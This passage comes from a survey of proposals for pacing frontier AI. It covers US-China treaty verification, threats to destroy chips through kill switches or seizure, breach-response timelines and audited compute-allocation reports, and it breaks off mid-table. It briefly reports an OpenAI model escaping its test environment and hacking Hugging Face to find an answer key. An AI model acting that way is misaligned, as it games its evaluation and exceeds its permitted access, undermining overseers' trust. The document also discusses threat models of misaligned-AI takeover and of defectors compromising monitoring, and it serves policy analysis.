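If the United States and China agreed to pause training today, they would probably have to switch data centres off, because the technical tools for verifying workloads aren't ready to deploy. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, draws this conclusion. Inspectors and satellites can confirm that a building is using almost no power. Once they were ready, the technical tools would allow the two governments to turn the chips back on.

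A full shutdown would cut businesses and hospitals off from AI services overnight. Governments might keep some of those services running by removing the fast cables between racks, which requires inspectors but no new electronics. They could then let each data centre return to normal operation once it had passed its tests, starting with a few pilot sites. Removing the cables would leave more uncertainty than a full shutdown, because nobody knows exactly how much training the slower links would prevent.

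How ready the tools are also affects whether governments sign. A president choosing between an unverified deal and a shutdown may reject both. Inference-only checks that already worked at a few large sites would offer a third option and give AI companies less reason for the lobbying that Marsh expected. This is a good argument for funding the pilots now, even if a treaty seems unlikely. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the work takes at least a year, and a crisis might not allow that long.

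## What happens if one side breaks the agreement

Inspectors and sensors can report a breach but can't stop one, so Plan A relies on a threat to deter cheating. If the agreement breaks down, each side can destroy the AI chips that the other has built since signing it. The AI Futures Project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutually assured destruction. Under that doctrine, neither superpower would launch nuclear weapons because the other would retaliate with its own.

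Plan A needs this threat because it lets compute grow so fast. By 2034 the scenario's world has 60 billion H100-equivalents, as Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, reports. That is about 200 times the stock at the start of the deal. Under the project's rule that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2029 would take

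365 days / 5^(log₁₀ 200) ≈ 9 days.

Destroying the new chips would leave both countries with roughly the hardware they had in 2029. A renewed race would then be about as fast as the one they had avoided, at least in terms of hardware.

### How each side could destroy the other's chips

In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo describes two methods and recommends using both.

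One option is a remote kill switch. Each new American chip would need regular codes from China to keep working, and each new Chinese chip would need them from the United States. A government could disable its rival's new chips without a military attack by no longer sending codes. But the other side might have found a way around the switch, and politicians may not trust a mechanism they can't understand.

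Under the other method, each country would build its new data centres in a country bordering its rival, the United States in Mongolia and China in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each could send troops to seize the other's data centres. Kokotajlo expects the owners to destroy their own chips first to prevent their capture. This would do enormous economic damage but kill few people, whereas a Chinese missile attack on data centres in Northern Virginia could start a world war.

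Canada and Mongolia might refuse to host the chips. Kokotajlo says other countries would probably accept in return for money, a share of the data centres or a say in how AI develops. The hosts would also gain the power to destroy the chips on their territory, so negotiators would have to agree on which countries could be trusted with that power.

The two methods could undermine each other. If China captured working American chips in Mongolia, it would already control the codes that keep them running. If each country captured the other's chips, China would end up with the American 35% of world compute and the United States with China's 20%, based on the scenario's 2040 shares. To prevent this, either the owners must reliably destroy their chips before capture, or every chip should need codes from both governments.

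### What would count as a reason to strike

Kokotajlo wants a strike to badly hurt the country that launches it, so that no government threatens one over a tariff. He gives the example of a Chinese company starting research on AIs that learn continually on the job. Continual learning might make the AIs much more capable and break existing alignment techniques. Outsiders would see the work in the published research, and American officials would ask the Chinese regulator to stop it. If the regulator refused, the United States could impose tariffs or other penalties. It would destroy China's chips only if it feared something worse than losing its own.

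He expects this to prevent the most frightening projects while leaving governments to bargain over the rest. But neither side knows exactly where the line is, so a government could move towards an intelligence explosion in small steps, none of them alarming enough to justify wrecking the world economy.

### From the breach to the response

The times in this table are illustrative, and actual times would depend on the kind of breach and how much the governments had prepared.

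| Step | What happens | Possible time |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Outsiders spot forbidden work in the public logs, or a sensor raises an alarm | Seconds to days; weeks if only random sampling can find it |
| Confirmation | The rival demands an explanation and asks the owner to stop | Hours to weeks |
| Decision | The rival's leaders choose whether to destroy the chips | Minutes to days |
| Destruction | The rival withholds its codes, or sends troops or missiles | Until the last code expires; hours to days for an attack |
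| Retaliation | The defector does the same to its rival's new chips | About the same again |

Kokotajlo argues that public research logs would let others detect violations about as quickly as possible. Monthly audits would leave a company weeks to work unobserved, and a small team of auditors might mistake dangerous training for harmless alignment research. Rival companies reading the logs would have the expertise and the motive to object.

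In his critique for Forethought, Davidson expects that a serious defector would first compromise the monitoring. It would copy its model weights and new algorithms to a safe place as it went, and prepare to defend its data centres for as long as possible, perhaps by flying in troops. He suggests barring each country's military from the area around its own data centres.

Delay becomes much more harmful as the deal goes on. The next table is based on an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2029, with the fivefold rule applied to the growth in compute.

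| Delay before the chips stop | Explosion completed in 2033 | In 2034 | In 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.3% | 0.5% | 7% |
| 1 day | 7% | 11% | Finished |
| 3 days | 21% | 33% | Finished |
| 10 days | 68% | Finished | Finished |

These percentages are shares of the time the explosion takes. Capability would probably rise fastest near the end, so an early interruption could prevent more than the percentages suggest. A single defector would also have only part of the world's chips. In 2040 the United States would have 35% of them, down from 80% before the deal. By the same rule, that would stretch the explosion from 14 hours to about 25, but a government that took two days to decide would still be too late.

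### Telling a breach from an accident

AI companies can break rules without their government knowing, and AIs can do so without their company knowing. Kokotajlo discusses a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to look for an answer key. If a similar model used a data centre's chips to train a successor, Chinese officials might see an American breach while American officials were still finding out what had happened.

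Most alarms might be accidents. If a government deliberately broke the agreement once every 20 years, and equally alarming accidents happened once a year, only one alarm in 21 would be deliberate. Striking at the first alarm would nearly always be a mistake. Officials would learn more by asking the owner to switch the chips off and checking whether it did. That might take a few hours, which is an acceptable delay in 2033 but a very dangerous one in 2040.

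The kill switch, which shuts down data centres that stop receiving valid codes, has the same problem. If each code lasted an hour, a damaged cable could shut down a country's data centres and look like an attack. Codes that lasted a week would keep the data centres running through most faults, but a country that broke the agreement could also keep using its chips for up to a week. The governments could reduce false shutdowns by sending the codes through several independent channels and testing them often, but they would still have to weigh the remaining risk against the time a cheating country would have.

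### Would a government carry out the threat?

Davidson mainly worries that a government able to destroy the defector's chips would decide not to. Under nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps Russia from attacking the United States. By the same logic, if the United States broke the agreement, the threat of retaliation would protect it, because China wouldn't destroy American data centres if it expected to lose its own.

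A leader deciding whether to strike would compare the cost with the danger that a strike removes. In simplified form, striking makes sense if

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance of disaster if the defector carries on, *q* is the chance if both sides lose their new chips, *L* is the loss from a disaster and *C* is the economic cost. Suppose the chance would fall from 40% to 30%. The leader should strike only if the economic cost is less than a tenth of the loss from the disaster. A very frightening breach might therefore not be enough, if the defector had already saved its weights and a strike would only delay it.

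The economic cost of destroying the chips also rises quickly. Hamamoto reports that in the scenario, AIs and robots do about 20% of all work by economic value in 2032 and about 85% in 2035. By 2034, new chips make up more than 99% of the world's compute. Davidson adds that the governments would have to destroy chip factories and robots too, or the defector could quickly rebuild. He notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied Washington to remove export controls on its chips, and he expects far greater pressure against destroying most of the physical economy. But the explosion is faster by then, so stopping it is worth more.

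China's threat to retaliate is less credible than the United States'. Each country keeps some chips in "cold storage", beyond its rival's reach, in proportion to what it had before the deal. By Davidson's figures, destroying everything else would raise the American advantage in compute over China from less than 2:1 to 10:1. Retaliation would therefore widen the American lead whichever side carried it out, so China would need to be more afraid of superintelligence, or of American domination, before it struck.

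Nuclear weapons also make enforcement harder, because a defector could announce that it would treat any attack on its data centres as an act of war. Under the agreement such an attack would not count as one, but the defector would already have broken the agreement. Placing the data centres abroad makes a nuclear response less likely, since the attacker wouldn't have to strike its rival's territory. The kill switch is a more credible threat still, because the government only has to stop issuing codes. If the codes stopped automatically unless leaders renewed them, the leaders' hesitation would no longer help the defector, but every political crisis would risk shutting down the world's computers.

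Davidson suggests that once human leaders are too slow to make the decision, highly reliable AI systems could destroy data centres without human approval when they detect a violation, much as Consensus-1 enforces the treaty in *AI 2027*. This would remove the temptation to back down, but no human would be able to check for a false alarm first.

Kokotajlo accepts that governments might not strike. He imagines that a new American president favours AI, and that several companies have a plausible argument that they can now build superintelligence safely. Other countries have doubts but aren't frightened enough to destroy the world economy, so the United States goes ahead. Kokotajlo thinks this would still be better than today's race, because researchers would have had years to study and criticise the safety case. He does expect governments to strike if they believe the United States will use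 superintelligence to conquer the world.

His reply is persuasive if governments judge the danger well. If they misjudge it, the explosion happens with far more compute than it would have without the deal. Compute destruction therefore looks like a fairly good deterrent against an obvious bid for world domination in the early 2030s, but a poor one against a gradual or ambiguous breach later.

### What would survive the destruction

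Even a successful strike wouldn't return the world to 2029 conditions. Some hidden chips might remain, and the plan includes a larger stock of chips in cold storage, which is meant to restore the old balance of compute. Better algorithms would also survive.

Suppose that algorithms halved the compute needed for a given result every two years. After ten years, each chip would do the work of 32. If that had the same effect as 32 times as many chips, an explosion on the surviving hardware would take

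365 days / 5^(log₁₀ 32) ≈ 32 days,

and not a year. Plan A tries to slow algorithmic progress partly for this reason. Destroying the chips would still be worthwhile, since a month is much longer than 14 hours, but it would not make the situation as safe as it was before the deal.

Davidson also asks what happens when a third power catches up. Europe might place some of its data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. Neither country could then destroy all of Europe's compute alone. If China and Europe cheated together, the United States couldn't stop them. Dual codes could be extended to more countries, but each new government could then shut down the system by accident or for political gain.

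### How the authors expect the agreement to weaken

According to Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the project's own analysis gives the agreement roughly a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were the same each year, it would be

1 − 0.52^(1/10) ≈ 6.3% a year,

or about 51% over the eleven years from 2029 to 2040. So the authors treat serious trouble as about as likely as not. "Seriously impaired" includes cases where the deal survives in a weaker form, so the chance of complete collapse must be lower.

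Kokotajlo thinks the most likely failure is that regulators will approve a dangerous AI because they wrongly believe it is safe, especially in the early years when they have less experience. Compute destruction does little to prevent this, because no government would see a reason to strike. He ranks a breakdown of the deal second. Governments might fail to agree on what is too dangerous, or a war over Taiwan might end the inspections. Once the two sides could no longer see each other's research, each would assume that the other was racing.

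The project has played about ten war games that start with the two governments already interested in something like Plan A. Kokotajlo says these go much better on average than its other games. But in roughly two of them, governments limited compute without opening up the research. Few people could study the AIs, so alignment made little progress. A new administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AIs took over. Ten games are weak evidence about how often real agreements would fail, but they do show how a change of president could lead to a faster race after years of delay.

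### Plan B: acting against China without an agreement

Plan B is the main alternative for a government that wants more time but doesn't trust China. In Hamamoto's summary of the project's 2026 text, the US president announces an American-led coalition whose members get access to frontier AI if they follow its rules. Countries that stay out become adversaries. The major American companies' staff, chips and algorithms go into a single project under the president's ultimate control, much as in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.

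The United States then tries to hold China back and use the extra time for safety research. Other countries ask how they can check that the United States is following its own rules, but it won't let foreign inspectors into its data centres. Cyberattacks escalate to physical sabotage. By 2031 the president's advisers are pressing him to either hand control to AIs that may not be safe or escalate towards war.

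The authors write that they have "complicated feelings" about this plan. It could provide more time than relying on a leading company to slow down voluntarily, but they see a high risk of war and consider even a well-run version "significantly worse than Plan A or Plan S". They also fear that a government would carry out the sabotage without the slowdown, which would add an early conflict and more concentrated power to the dangers of an ordinary race.

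Lifland estimated how each plan would turn out if the United States started attempting it in early 2029. The takeoff column shows the time between AI that automates coding and AI that could take over the world.

| Plan | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 42% |
| B: sabotage | About 3 years with physical attacks, 2 with cyberattacks | 50% | 25% |
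| D: race | About 1 year | 25% | 10% |

By these figures, Plan B doubles the chance of avoiding a takeover compared with a race, and Plan A nearly triples it but still leaves a 28% chance of takeover. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is substantially better. Kokotajlo cites roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe under Plan A, so the authors differ quite a lot on how safe their recommendation would be. Five of them put the chance that Plan B happens at 8–15%.

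Kokotajlo made a point about domestic regulation that gives another reason to doubt sabotage. He thinks Chinese companies get so many of their ideas from American ones that slowing American research would be the most effective way to slow China's. If he is right, a president could gain some of Plan B's extra time without sabotage. China might still use that time to catch up, though he considers this danger small.

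### Deterrence by sabotage

An earlier proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), would also use threats against AI projects, but without first requiring a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which proposed it, argues that a state making an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals could start with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres.

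Under MAIM, unlike Plan B, any major power may carry out sabotage, including against the United States. MAIM is meant to keep every power from seeking dominance, whereas Plan B is meant to preserve an American lead.

| | MAIM | Compute destruction in Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement needed | No, though one could help | Yes |
| What justifies an attack | A rival's bid for dominance | A breach too dangerous to tolerate, or the deal's collapse |
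| Target | The threatening AI project | Nearly all of the defector's new chips |
| Cost to the attacker | Whatever retaliation follows | The expected loss of its own new chips |
| Location of data centres | Preferably far from cities | In countries that the rival could easily invade |

Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend agreeing on a ladder of responses and making data centres more transparent, so that a small attack doesn't grow into a war by mistake. Plan A goes further on transparency by requiring companies to publish their research, but it leaves governments to decide their responses case by case.

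MAIM's threat is more credible because a government could damage one dangerous project without giving up most of its own economy, so it might act sooner. But the attack would be more likely to lead to war, because the data centre could be on the rival's home soil. Cyberattacks would be less provocative, but the target could repair its systems or move the work elsewhere.

According to the Longterm Wiki, an automatically generated overview, critics at MIRI, RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy object that governments may not detect a dangerous project in time, that the red lines are unclear, that attacks could escalate, and that AI is too different from nuclear weapons to compare the two. Supporters reply that states can already sabotage each other's AI projects, so MAIM describes a danger that exists whether or not anyone endorses it. They add that MAIM could support later cooperation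 and verification.

Plan A's public logs largely resolve the objection about visibility for research on declared chips, and its foreign data centres reduce the risk of escalation, but the red lines are still unclear. Governments could agree in advance that certain acts, such as blocking inspectors or tampering with the kill switch, would lead to a shutdown within hours. These acts are easier to identify than a dangerous algorithm. A temporary shutdown would also be far easier to order than permanent destruction, and it could be reversed if it proved mistaken, because the chips would survive.

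## Verified reports of how companies use compute

Plan A's inspections and threats all depend on a treaty. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD), in which American companies would produce audited reports of how they use their compute. The companies could take this first step without a treaty.

Calls to pace AI had become common by then, but Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, and warns that policymakers will adopt a flawed version unless someone works out a better one first. Compute is a natural place to begin, since the UN Scientific Advisory Board had already listed how much compute there is and how it is allocated among the things that outsiders could verify now or soon.

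### From the log to the published report

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log every job that runs on its chips. Each entry would record the chip-hours used, the type of chip, and the person or account responsible. Entries for research jobs would also include the code and datasets, and entries for jobs that answer questions would include the model and the number of tokens. The log would omit transcripts of conversations that customers' contracts forbid the company to keep. If a job or an AI agent started further jobs, the log would link them.

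The company's staff, helped by AI classifiers, then sort the jobs by whether they make AI more capable. They also estimate how much compute sat idle, for example in spare machines or new racks not yet in use.

Simply adding up chip-hours would be misleading, so companies would convert them to H100-equivalents and publish the conversion ratios. On the figures in Dean's earlier forecast, one Nvidia GB300 does the work of about 7.5 H100s. Suppose a company serves customers with 100,000 H100s and does research on 20,000 GB300s. Research takes 17% of its chips but

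20,000 × 7.5 / (100,000 + 20,000 × 7.5) = 60%

of its compute.

There are few established rules for compute accounting. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) found only one earlier set of openly available guidelines, from an industry body, and like those guidelines it recommends allowing some practical approximations. An approximation that is harmless in a voluntary report could matter a great deal under a legal limit.

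The auditor checks the log and the classification, and the company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks. The report would also explain the method, estimate the error rate and list any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would describe about 30 projects that the company had classed as not improving capabilities, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they used. If a tenth of that compute really belonged in the other category, the chance that the sample included at least one mislabelled project would be

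1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%.

If only 1% did, the chance would be 26% for one report but over 99% across a year of reports. Someone would still have to recognise what the project was from a short description.

### Who audits, and what the government does

Dean and Larsen want an independent third party to do the auditing. In its August proposals, the AI Futures Project suggested that the government could certify auditors, much as it approves the organisations that accredit colleges or inspect ships. The auditors would work inside the company with about the same access as its employees. A government agency could also audit companies, but it might need an act of Congress to compel audits.

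The government's other role is to penalize false reports. Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosures into the safety frameworks that large AI developers publish under SB 53, a California law, and then move them into financial filings or a dedicated regulation, where executives could face real liability. They expect companies to check their figures more carefully if a chief executive could be liable for false ones.

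Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues more bluntly for penalties. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared outside monitoring of his company to bank supervision. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. The same criticism applies to a voluntary VCAD, since a company could stop publishing as soon as the figures became embarrassing.

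Making VCAD compulsory would take time. In August the project wrote that the US government could already require companies to pace. A commenter on the AI Futures Project blog objected that no existing statute explicitly mentions compute allocation, so an agency relying on one would have a weak legal basis, and that passing a new law would be too slow for the timelines under discussion. This is a strong objection to an immediate federal mandate, but a weaker one to VCAD, because companies can begin on their own and Congress could later adopt the process they had tested.

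### Does every way of pacing AI need these reports?

Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every way of pacing AI, short of switching the chips off, needs something like these disclosures (VCAD). He says this includes rules that don't mention compute.

One example is a deployment lag, which bars a company from using a new model for its own AI research until some months have passed. To enforce the lag, an auditor would have to verify the company's claims about which models were running on all of its internal chips, and be sure that it had no other chips. Rules about safeguards require the same kind of check. If a company may not train large models until it has installed certain protections, an auditor has to confirm that none of its data centres, including any hidden ones, is training one in the meantime.

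A freeze on new data centres is a counterexample. It would slow research by limiting the supply of chips, and it is much milder than switching off existing chips. Inspectors could enforce it by counting buildings and chips, without learning what the chips were computing. A company could respond by moving compute from customers to research, but only to a limited extent. If research already took 66% of its compute and 7% was idle, cutting off all customers would raise research's share to at most 93%, a 1.4-fold increase.

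So Lifland is right to say "nearly". But a freeze on data centres restricts customers and safety researchers as much as anyone else. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that such moratoriums are unattractive on their own because of their side effects, and prefers a hard cap on research compute. Lifland's argument is most convincing for rules that slow research while letting the rest of the business grow, because an auditor can't enforce them without distinguishing research compute from other compute.

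Lifland also argues that delaying training runs achieves little if research continues. Researchers keep finding better algorithms during the delay, and the company can use them all at once when it resumes training. This build-up, which Lifland calls a "software overhang", could cause a sudden jump in capability, and China could steal the algorithms before they are used. Slowing the research itself avoids the build-up, but requires auditors to measure how much compute goes into research. He says he has medium confidence in these arguments.

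### Moving compute away from capabilities research

Dean and Larsen's second proposal uses the reports to slow AI development. A company would cap the share of its compute that goes to capabilities research and use the rest to serve customers, watch for misuse and study safety. The table gives their example. They also count the small part of customer service whose results feed back into training.

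| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer service that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| **Total for capabilities** | **66%** | **20%** |
| Other customer service | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The share of compute for capabilities falls from 66% to 20%, a factor of 3.3. Most of the freed compute goes to customers, who get about 2.5 times as much service. The proposal should therefore hurt companies less than a pause would, because they can still earn money from the chips if customers want that much more of the existing models.

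Progress need not slow by a factor of 3.3, because research also depends on people and AIs having good ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If labour stays the same, a 3.3-fold cut in compute makes progress 3.3^0.45 ≈ 1.7 times slower. But AIs that do research also run on chips, and Dean and Larsen count that use as capabilities compute. If AIs did all the research and their number fell in proportion to compute, labour and compute would both shrink 3.3-fold and progress would be 3.3 times slower. Other estimates fall between these two.

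| Basis for the estimate | Implied exponent | Slowdown from a 3.3-fold cut |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's model, with labour unchanged | 0.45 | 1.7 times |
| Forethought: 3.5 times the compute makes research 1.9 times faster | 0.51 | 1.8 times |
| Larsen: a tenth of the compute makes an intelligence explosion six times slower | 0.78 | 2.5 times |
| Greenblatt's model, with labour falling as much as compute | 1 | 3.3 times |

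Anthropic's recent acceleration gives some reason to think that research compute matters. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would also have increased its research compute to keep its faster researchers supplied. After allowing for this, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI alone and thinks the result favours rules that restrict research compute.

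A cap on the percentage loosens by itself as companies buy chips. If a company's compute grew by a factor of 2.25 a year, as the world's does in *AI 2027*, 20% of it would equal the original 66% after

ln 3.3 / ln 2.25 ≈ 1.5 years.

Progress would still be slower than without the cap, but the company would be doing as much research as when the cap began. A cap on the absolute amount would avoid this, though companies would probably resist it more.

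In the version on the group's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They don't think a year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that time to agree on Plan A or a shutdown.

### What counts as capabilities research

The cap's effect depends on which work the company counts towards it. Dean and Larsen count any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. This includes training better models, experimenting on algorithms and data, producing or filtering training data, and running AIs that help with any of these. A safety project that also produced a better training method would count towards the cap.

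They admit that many cases are borderline and that they have no precise definition. They think the exact wording matters little, as long as a company can't get large gains in capability from compute that falls outside the definition. The broad definition helps prevent that, but it may also discourage some useful safety research, because a team whose work might improve the model would have to compete for the same scarce 20% as the teams trying to improve it.

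The AI Futures Project's August proposals instead suggested requiring companies to devote, for example, 70% of their compute to outside customers and 25% to safety research whose code and results they published. Auditors wouldn't need to judge whether a project was really about safety, because a company that used the safety share for capabilities research would pay for the work and then share the results with its competitors. However, safety teams might avoid testing their company's best models and algorithms for fear of revealing them to competitors. The group suggested starting with a 5% minimum and raising it if the arrangement worked.

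### What an error of 6% would allow

Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown. A company has little reason to falsify its compute allocation if it publishes the figures only to inform people, but it would have a strong reason if a cap cost it billions of dollars in lost research. Reports could also be wrong without anyone lying, because staff under pressure may classify borderline projects in whichever way suits the company.

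They therefore propose additional auditing measures, which they argue could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to evade the rules. The August proposals mention tools that could strengthen such an audit, including interviews with whistleblowers, software proofs of what a chip is running, and the network taps that others are developing for treaties. The 6% estimate comes from analysing the method, and a trial audit might produce a different number.

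If it means 6% of the company's total compute, its importance depends on how tight the cap is. The last column below uses the exponent of 0.45.

| Reported share for capabilities | Largest true share | Extra research compute | Extra speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 30% | 13% |
| 15% | 21% | 40% | 16% |
| 5% | 11% | 120% | 43% |

At 20%, a dishonest company would still have cut its research compute by a factor of 2.5, so most of the slowdown would survive. At 5%, the share that the August minimums would have left for capabilities, the company could more than double its research. (If the 6% is relative to the reported figure, the 20% could be at most 21.2%, and the error would hardly matter.)

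The same error is more serious for a rule that forbids something outright. Anthropic had over a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Over 150 days, 6% of a million could perform

60,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 1.3 × 10^7 ≈ 3 × 10^26 operations,

about 15 times what GPT-4 took. That is small by the standards of late 2026, but a company could do a good deal of forbidden work with it. An audit that is accurate enough to enforce a 20% cap may therefore be unable to enforce a ban on a particular kind of experiment.

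### What companies did in late 2026

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded outside evaluators. It has also published its own figures on compute allocation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and plans to have outside evaluators monitor them. This is close to VCAD, although evaluators monitoring these figures may not test them as hard as auditors enforcing a cap would.

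On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted better alignment and better security for its model weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" given that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

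Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates a much smaller effect. In the project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Amodei's estimate is of how long one training run will wait, while Lifland's is of how much later dangerous AI will arrive if Anthropic's other research continues. The difference is the software overhang from Lifland's earlier argument.

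Lifland is keener on waiting periods, which work like deployment lags. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes that the law include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AIs build their successors without human intervention. Companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version voluntarily.

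| Step | What it delays | Project's estimate of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day waiting period throughout the takeoff | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day waiting period from January 2027 | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
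| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 15% cap on capabilities compute from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

These estimates all come from the project's own models and are very uncertain. The waiting-period estimates also generously assume that the rule covers every small improvement to a model. Even so, the ranking is plausible, because the steps near the bottom slow research for longer.

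The six-week delay may be worth more than the model's estimate if Anthropic uses the time well. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. In Greenblatt's model, a company that lost a fifth of its research labour would progress about 12% more slowly while the change lasted. But outsiders can't tell how Anthropic is using its chips during the delay. An audited report for November and December would show whether the compute went to safety work or to other capabilities research.

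OpenAI has slowed down less deliberately. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) reports that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed the company by weeks to months. Parrack thinks a steadier pace might avoid enough of these setbacks to lose little or no speed overall.

The AI Futures Project and Amodei disagree about what should trigger a slowdown. Amodei would block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. Westover objects in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026) that nobody knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe, and that auditors under commercial pressure would approve risky models on the basis of confusing arguments. Compliance with a compute cap is easier to judge, and the cap takes effect before anyone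 has built the dangerous model.

But in its August proposals, the project had named risk-based limits as its best guess at the ideal system, once competent institutions existed to run them. It also conceded that a constant cap on compute gains most of its time early in the takeoff, when time is less valuable. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (posting on LessWrong as elifland and romeo, 2026) rate caps as about as good as deployment lags or slightly better. If politics were no obstacle, they would use a cap for its immediate effect and a lag for its long-term benefits.

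### Trade secrets

An auditor would see much of what a company most wants to hide, including its code and datasets. Anthropic allowed something similar when it gave METR deep access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but it kept the right to redact anything that wasn't public. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers go faster. METR could still freely publish its main conclusions about risk and tell readers whether those conclusions depended on redacted material.

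This suggests that an auditor can work inside a leading company without leaking its methods, but also that readers may have to trust much of what the auditor says. VCAD requires less of this trust because the totals are the conclusion. A competitor might learn from them how fast a company's business is growing, but wouldn't learn its algorithms. The company would have to give up any right to redact the totals, the error estimate or the list of unresolved discrepancies. The AI Futures Project also suggests using AIs as auditors, since the company could wipe their memories afterwards.

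### Antitrust

American law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and it can also apply to agreements to slow research. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the major carmakers for conspiring to hold back the development of pollution controls, and the companies settled. If AI companies agreed to cap capabilities research at 20%, they could face a similar case, even if their reasons were good. Frequent reports might also make it easier for them to coordinate without an explicit agreement.

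An anonymous blog post, POP RDI; RET;'s *dario, please!* (2026), interprets Amodei's September essay as an attempt to win an antitrust waiver for the leading companies and rules against their open-weight competitors. The post offers no evidence about his motives, but suspicion would be warranted if an exemption let a few companies set the industry's pace in private.

VCAD doesn't need such an exemption. Each company can publish its own figures and set its own cap, and Larsen and Dean hope that competitors will follow in a "race to the top" once they can believe each other's claims. This approach is legally safer than an agreement but less reliable, because a company that slows down alone may lose customers before anyone follows. A cap set by law would solve both problems, because companies would be obeying a rule rather than making a deal. If Congress were too slow, the antitrust defence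 in the Defense Production Act might cover a joint cap.

### Foreign rivals

Chinese companies wouldn't have to publish anything or slow down. Parrack replies that America's main advantage is its compute, which he puts at nine times China's, and that it can afford to spend some of this advantage on safety. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. If the American company devoted 20% of its compute to capabilities and the Chinese one 66%, the American company would still have

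3.5 × 20 / 66 ≈ 1.06

times as much research compute. With a 15% cap it would have only 0.8 times as much.

The answer changes if China pools its compute and America doesn't, a possibility Parrack discusses. If four American companies shared all of America's compute equally, each would have 2.25 times China's total, but a 20% cap would limit each company's research to 0.45 times China's total. A single Chinese project that put 66% of the country's compute into research would have about 1.5 times as much research compute as any of the four. The AI Futures Project has seen no sign of such a merger, but an American slowdown might give Beijing a reason to try one.

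Pacing would also slow China somewhat, as Kokotajlo argues. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is 4 to 8 months behind in raw capabilities but would take about a year to catch up if American research stopped. Larsen and Dean estimate that their 15% cap would use up about that much time, though American companies would still make some progress. The US government could loosen the cap if China came close to overtaking the United States, but it would need up-to-date information about Chinese AI to do so in time.

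## Whether Washington and Beijing would agree

Plan A needs the United States and China to sign the same agreement, whereas an American company can publish audited compute figures on its own. President Trump and China's President Xi met three times in 2026 and discussed AI in September and November. Those discussions give some evidence of how close the two governments are to such an agreement.

### What an agreement needs

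Any agreement the project describes depends on four political conditions. Leaders have to believe the technology is dangerous. The leading side needs a reason to stop, and the trailing side needs a reason not to wait until it has caught up. Both sides have to tolerate foreign inspectors. The two scenarios meet these conditions in different ways.

| Condition | Slowdown ending of *AI 2027* | Plan A |
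|---|---|---|
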